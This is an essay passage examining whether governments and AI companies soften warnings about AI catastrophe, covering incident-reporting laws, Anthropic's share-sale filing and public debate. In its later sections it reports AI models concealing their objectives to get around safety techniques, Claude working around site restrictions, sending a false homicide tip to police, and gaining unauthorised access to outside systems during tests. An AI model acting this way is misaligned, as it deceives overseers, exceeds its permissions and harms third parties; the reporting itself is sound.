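Sunak had proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science. The second International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, was published in February 2026 and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It judged that current systems could not yet escape human control but were improving in relevant abilities. This is milder than talk of extinction, but it is based on the evidence, and the report discusses the worst cases openly.

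The European Commission has also raised the subject. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the experts' statement on extinction in her annual address in September 2023, and Constantin reported that the EU called for global rules the same week Trump dismissed the danger. In China, a national standards committee revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, and the published text lists loss of human control as a risk. But publishing a framework is different from warning the public, and China's early handling of Covid-19 is a reason not to assume that officials there say in public what they say to each other.

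António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has been among the most outspoken officials. In July 2026 he said that an experiment was under way on human societies "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

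allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres said the aim was not to "spread fear". He said this while asking governments to take the warnings seriously, so the phrase is poor evidence that a speaker is hiding something. Sunak's wish not to be alarmist is poor evidence for the same reason.

The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Several of its members later objected to apocalyptic rhetoric from people in the industry. One of them, Joelle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She wanted scientists to work out what they know and what they don't, so her argument was about evidence rather than public panic. Barral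 is also an executive at Google DeepMind, a company that strict rules would affect.

### Sanders and the frightened public

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, called AI a "national emergency" in a speech in early December 2026 and said leading experts warned it could "potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). Only the president can formally declare such an emergency (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026), so the speech had no legal effect. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Politicians can gain from sounding an alarm as well as from playing one down, and the speech helped make the case for his bill.

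Bernie Sanders said in a speech that he expected some people to call him an alarmist (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The same article reports a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Officials therefore can't keep most Americans from having this thought by staying quiet, because most already have it.

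People can tell a pollster that humanity may be in danger without feeling very frightened, so the poll doesn't show how they would respond to a specific warning. The clearest public response so far has been political. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Many voters were worried about electricity bills, water and farmland rather than extinction. Even so, officials have more reason to expect votes against the industry than a stampede, though they may call both panic.

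### Who would hear about an AI accident?

Warnings about AI can be about an emergency already under way as well as future danger. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the company's staff would probably be the first to know, and new laws determine which officials they must tell.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes injury and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. The table compares the law with its counterparts in New York and the European Union.

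| Law | Whom the developer tells | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report from that office |
| EU AI Act | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No automatic publication of reports |

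Suppose a company in California discovers on 1 March that one of its models has been deceiving staff to get round their controls. If this counts as a critical safety incident, the company has until 16 March to report it. The company must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement", according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. It must also state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

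The emergency office may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But journalists can't get it through a public-records request, because SB 53 exempts these reports, as the law firm DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. Readers of the following year's summary might learn that one such incident occurred, but not whose model was involved.

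SB 53 gives the company 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority could then use its ordinary powers to warn the public, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. Whether people are warned could therefore depend on a decision much like the one Sonoma County's officials faced during the 2017 fires.

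Large developers must also send the Californian office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential too, according to the bill's text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*. If a company concluded that a model it had not released could cause a catastrophe, a few state officials might know this while the public did not. The public can report incidents to the office, but someone outside the company would rarely know about one.

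New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but reports still go to the state rather than the public. The EU's rule covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act. It requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. EU authorities must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential.

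Under all three laws, the public would hear about an accident with visible victims, because nobody could hide it, but a near miss inside a laboratory might stay secret. The openness about near misses that Guterres called for would inform the public only if governments shared the reports with people other than officials.

None of this secrecy is evidence that officials fear panic. SB 53 requires agencies to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before they disclose anything. An official who expected panic could cite public safety to justify withholding a report, but the term also covers withholding instructions that would help an attacker. Publishing each incident on a fixed date, with the dangerous details removed, would make it harder to withhold reports for fear of panic while still keeping those instructions secret.

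### Other reasons for mild language

The simplest explanation for much of what US officials say is that they don't believe a catastrophe is coming. Trump says plainly that the feared events won't happen, and an official who agrees with him has nothing frightening to conceal. Sunak seems to have been uncertain instead, since he mentioned both the experts who feared extinction and those who rejected the idea.

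Uncertainty doesn't always lead officials to speak mildly, though. Burnham's experts were unsure how far AI development would go, and he treated their uncertainty as a reason to act. As with the failing dam, even a small chance of a severe enough disaster can justify a warning before the experts agree.

Economic and military competition is the best-documented motive in Washington. Trump and Johnson both stated this motive openly, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that the agreement Trump reached with AI executives in September relied mainly on self-regulation. Competition can also affect what officials believe. A president convinced the country must win a race has a reason to doubt anyone who says the race is dangerous, so his disbelief may be sincere and still depend on what he wants.

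The need for secrecy explains missing details better than it explains mild language. A government may have good reason to hide how a model helped someone design a weapon, since the method could help other attackers, but it has much less reason to hide that this happened or how worried its experts are. Britain's intelligence agencies contributed to the analysis that Sunak published in 2023, so even secretive organisations can describe a danger in general terms.

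Private briefings would help to distinguish these motives. An official who disbelieves the warnings should be as relaxed with her colleagues as on television. If she fears public alarm, she should be franker with colleagues and allies than with voters. An official worried about China might also be franker in private, so investigators would still need a record of her reasons. Until such records come out, we can fairly say only that officials like Trump and Johnson speak mildly and give reasons other than fear of public alarm.

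## Do AI developers soften warnings about AI catastrophe?

AI developers sometimes soften what they say, but there is no good evidence that they do it to prevent panic. Commercial interest, legal caution and the wish to sound reasonable explain the known cases better. Unlike most officials who have withheld warnings, several developers publicly warn about the danger of what they are building, and critics accuse them of exaggerating that danger to sell their products.

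In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, signed the statement on extinction that Sunak later quoted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has kept warning people since. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words. He wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for the power AI would bring. He thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

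### Sugar-coating and fear-mongering

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI companies and government needed to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He was talking about jobs, not extinction. He thought AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios suggested that the US government said little because it worried about losing ground to China or frightening workers. The worry about frightening workers comes close to a fear of public alarm, but Axios was describing a scenario that Amodei and others feared, not reporting an official's own explanation.

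Critics thought Amodei was exaggerating. A CNN (2025) commentary called him a salesman with an interest in making his product seem "so powerful it's scary". Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. This gives the critics some support, but it doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which still had almost four years to run. It is also some evidence against the idea that Anthropic's strategy is to frighten people, because a senior employee published it.

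David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made the harshest accusation. On 14 October 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means steering the rules to suit one company, for example by making them too expensive for start-ups to follow. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

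Anthropic later proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous AI systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal would apply to Anthropic and perhaps four other large developers. It would exempt start-ups, which counts against the accusation that Anthropic wants regulation to crush them. But a company can also gain from looking responsible. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Anthropic could make this offer without giving anything up unless its peers accepted. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

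None of this settles whether the warnings are sincere, because people can profit from a warning they believe. But it does mean that commercial interest can push a company either to play up warnings or to soften them. A frightening forecast about AI in general may advertise how powerful the technology is, while a frightening story about the company's own model may lose it customers.

### What Anthropic told investors

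What a company hides would depend on its motive for holding back. A company that feared panic would hide how likely a catastrophe was. One that wanted to protect its reputation would hide its mistakes, and its lawyers would avoid admissions and precise forecasts. A company might also hide a method because publishing it would help an attacker. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for the danger that true information could help someone cause harm.

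Anthropic's share sale lets readers compare the company's legal language with its public warnings. On 26 October 2026 it filed an S-1, the form a US company files before first selling shares to the public. The form must disclose the main risks to investors, who can sue if the company leaves out something important. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risks took up 93 of 335 pages. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at almost 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

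According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that it might therefore become worse at measuring whether the models were behaving as intended, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

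Anthropic was more guarded about extinction. It wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. The sentence gives no odds, so it is consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in five. Amodei has put the chance at 10% to 25%. Nolan describes this as the chance that AI destroys humanity, although in a 2023 interview Amodei spoke more broadly of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

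In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and complained that its filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passive voice matters because Anthropic referred to systems being "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy" without saying who would allow it, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that will make that decision.

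The filing is therefore milder than what the company's leaders have said. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, which would be a commercial motive. Legal caution is at least as likely an explanation. Companies usually describe what could go wrong without forecasting it, because a precise number gives investors something to attack in court. Understatement is legally risky too. Before the filing appeared, the website The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger, Hubinger would be on record contradicting it.

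Fear of panic is a poor explanation for the wording. Anyone could already read Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates, so leaving them out of a long legal document could not have kept the public calm.

### Reporting its own accidents

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, had taken actions on real websites that it should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described the real-world impact as minimal.

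Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some of the details. It said it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and that the organisations had asked not to be named. Both are ordinary reasons unrelated to public alarm. But without the names, readers can't easily check a claim of minimal impact.

One case could be checked because the Philadelphia police came forward. Claude had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. The tip arrived on 18 July and apparently did not divert police resources (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, two days before it published its report (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

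The police called this 81-day delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month. Anthropic had reportedly taken more than two months to discover what its model had done. If so, it knew about the tip for at most about 19 days before it told the police, and most of the delay was a failure of monitoring rather than concealment. A law like California's, whose deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, would not have shortened those two months.

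Anthropic could have spent the remaining days checking the facts, consulting lawyers or looking for similar cases. Nothing on the public record suggests that it waited because it expected people to panic, and a false tip on a police website seems unlikely to cause panic. It had also briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal tests after the incidents.

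An earlier set of incidents shows why a company might want more time. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records quickly so it could disclose the incidents soon. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that this search had missed a fourth case, from January.

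Anthropic staff found the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as serious. It published the fourth case on 9 September. If it had finished the larger search first, the public would have heard about the first three cases roughly six weeks later. It was better to publish early and correct the count, as health officials do with the first cases of a disease. The episode also suggests that companies should let outsiders look at their records, since preparing for one outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search.

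### Holding back a model but not the warning

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, saying that it had become much better at hacking. The company gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. According to The Next Web, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

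Anthropic announced the danger and held back the thing that could cause it, which is nearly the reverse of withholding a warning for fear of panic. It also had a good reason not to publish the flaws immediately. People only need to know that their browser has a serious flaw to install an update, while revealing exactly where the flaw is lets criminals attack everyone who hasn't updated. Security researchers have long handled this by telling the software's maker privately and publishing after a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the maker can't hide the flaw indefinitely.

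A similar approach would work for most other information hazards, because a developer can warn about a danger without explaining how to cause it. But even the news that something is possible can encourage attackers to try it, and a vague description may leave readers unable to judge whether the developer is exaggerating.

Some people suspected that the warning about Mythos was exaggerated, because calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice. So the warning had a sound basis, even if it was also good publicity.

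### What staff feel able to say

Employees often know more than the public about what a company is building, but may have promised to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks but had little obligation to share it, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns outside the companies. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories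 were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets. But if other channels failed, they wanted companies not to punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks.

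Agreements like OpenAI's can silence warnings even if nobody at the company has thought about panic. A company might use one to protect its secrets or reputation, but it would silence an engineer worried about a dangerous model as well as one who disliked his manager.

Confidentiality may also make public warnings less useful. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, so at least one current employee felt free to speak bluntly. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, so it is hard to argue that he was advertising the company.

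Other journalists criticised Coxon for offering no documents or specific examples. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "fomenting fear". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini wrote that his vague message was more likely to create anxiety than change, though she thought it might encourage others to speak. Her complaint fits the experiments on fear appeals, in which frightening messages worked better when they told people what they could do. A confidentiality agreement may have kept Coxon from giving the details his critics wanted, but whether one did isn't public.

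### Sounding reasonable

People also soften warnings when no contract requires it. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that many people who work on AI policy understate their worries to seem reasonable. He thought this backfires because listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by a belief and conclude that it is embarrassing. He thought they would take the same belief seriously if the speaker stated it plainly.

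The people Soares describes are afraid that listeners will laugh or stop inviting them to meetings, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that listeners will panic. But either fear can leave listeners uninformed. A minister who hears only about job losses and fake videos won't know that her adviser is worried about extinction.

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke more mildly about the dangers of AI than he had before. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that it was causing significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology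 goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He still did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed a statement that did. Altman gave no reason for his milder answers, and he may simply have followed the senator's lead.

Soares relied largely on his own conversations, and he may remember the people he persuaded better than those he put off. He had also just written a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he had reasons to favour blunt language. His advice is still sensible for anyone who shares his beliefs, but it would be bad advice for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand and tries to sound more certain to be heard.

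### If the warnings are wrong

Many experts speak mildly about superintelligence because they doubt that it will transform society in the way AI companies predict. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the time people and organisations need to change how they work will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology will. A hospital, for example, can't redesign its wards as fast as a company can release a new model.

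They think policy built around the arrival of superintelligence is aimed at the wrong problem. They want governments to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers a computer can check, where it excels, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

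The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the alarm more strongly. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. Millions of software developers use such agents every day, and he thinks nobody has reason to fear that these will go rogue in any alarming way. In Anthropic's incidents, agents did get into real organisations' systems, which counts against his view. But this happened because someone had mistakenly connected a test to the internet, and Newport could fairly reply that companies should fix their tests before they warn of catastrophe.

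If these critics are right, the companies' warnings do harm even though nobody panics. People worry needlessly, and legislators may focus on remote dangers while hospitals and power grids remain easy to attack. If the critics are wrong, precautions against superintelligence could come too late. A developer that kept its estimates secret would make this disagreement harder to settle, because critics can't correct a forecast they haven't seen. Critics also need detailed records of how AI systems have behaved in tests and ordinary use, and the companies hold most of those records.
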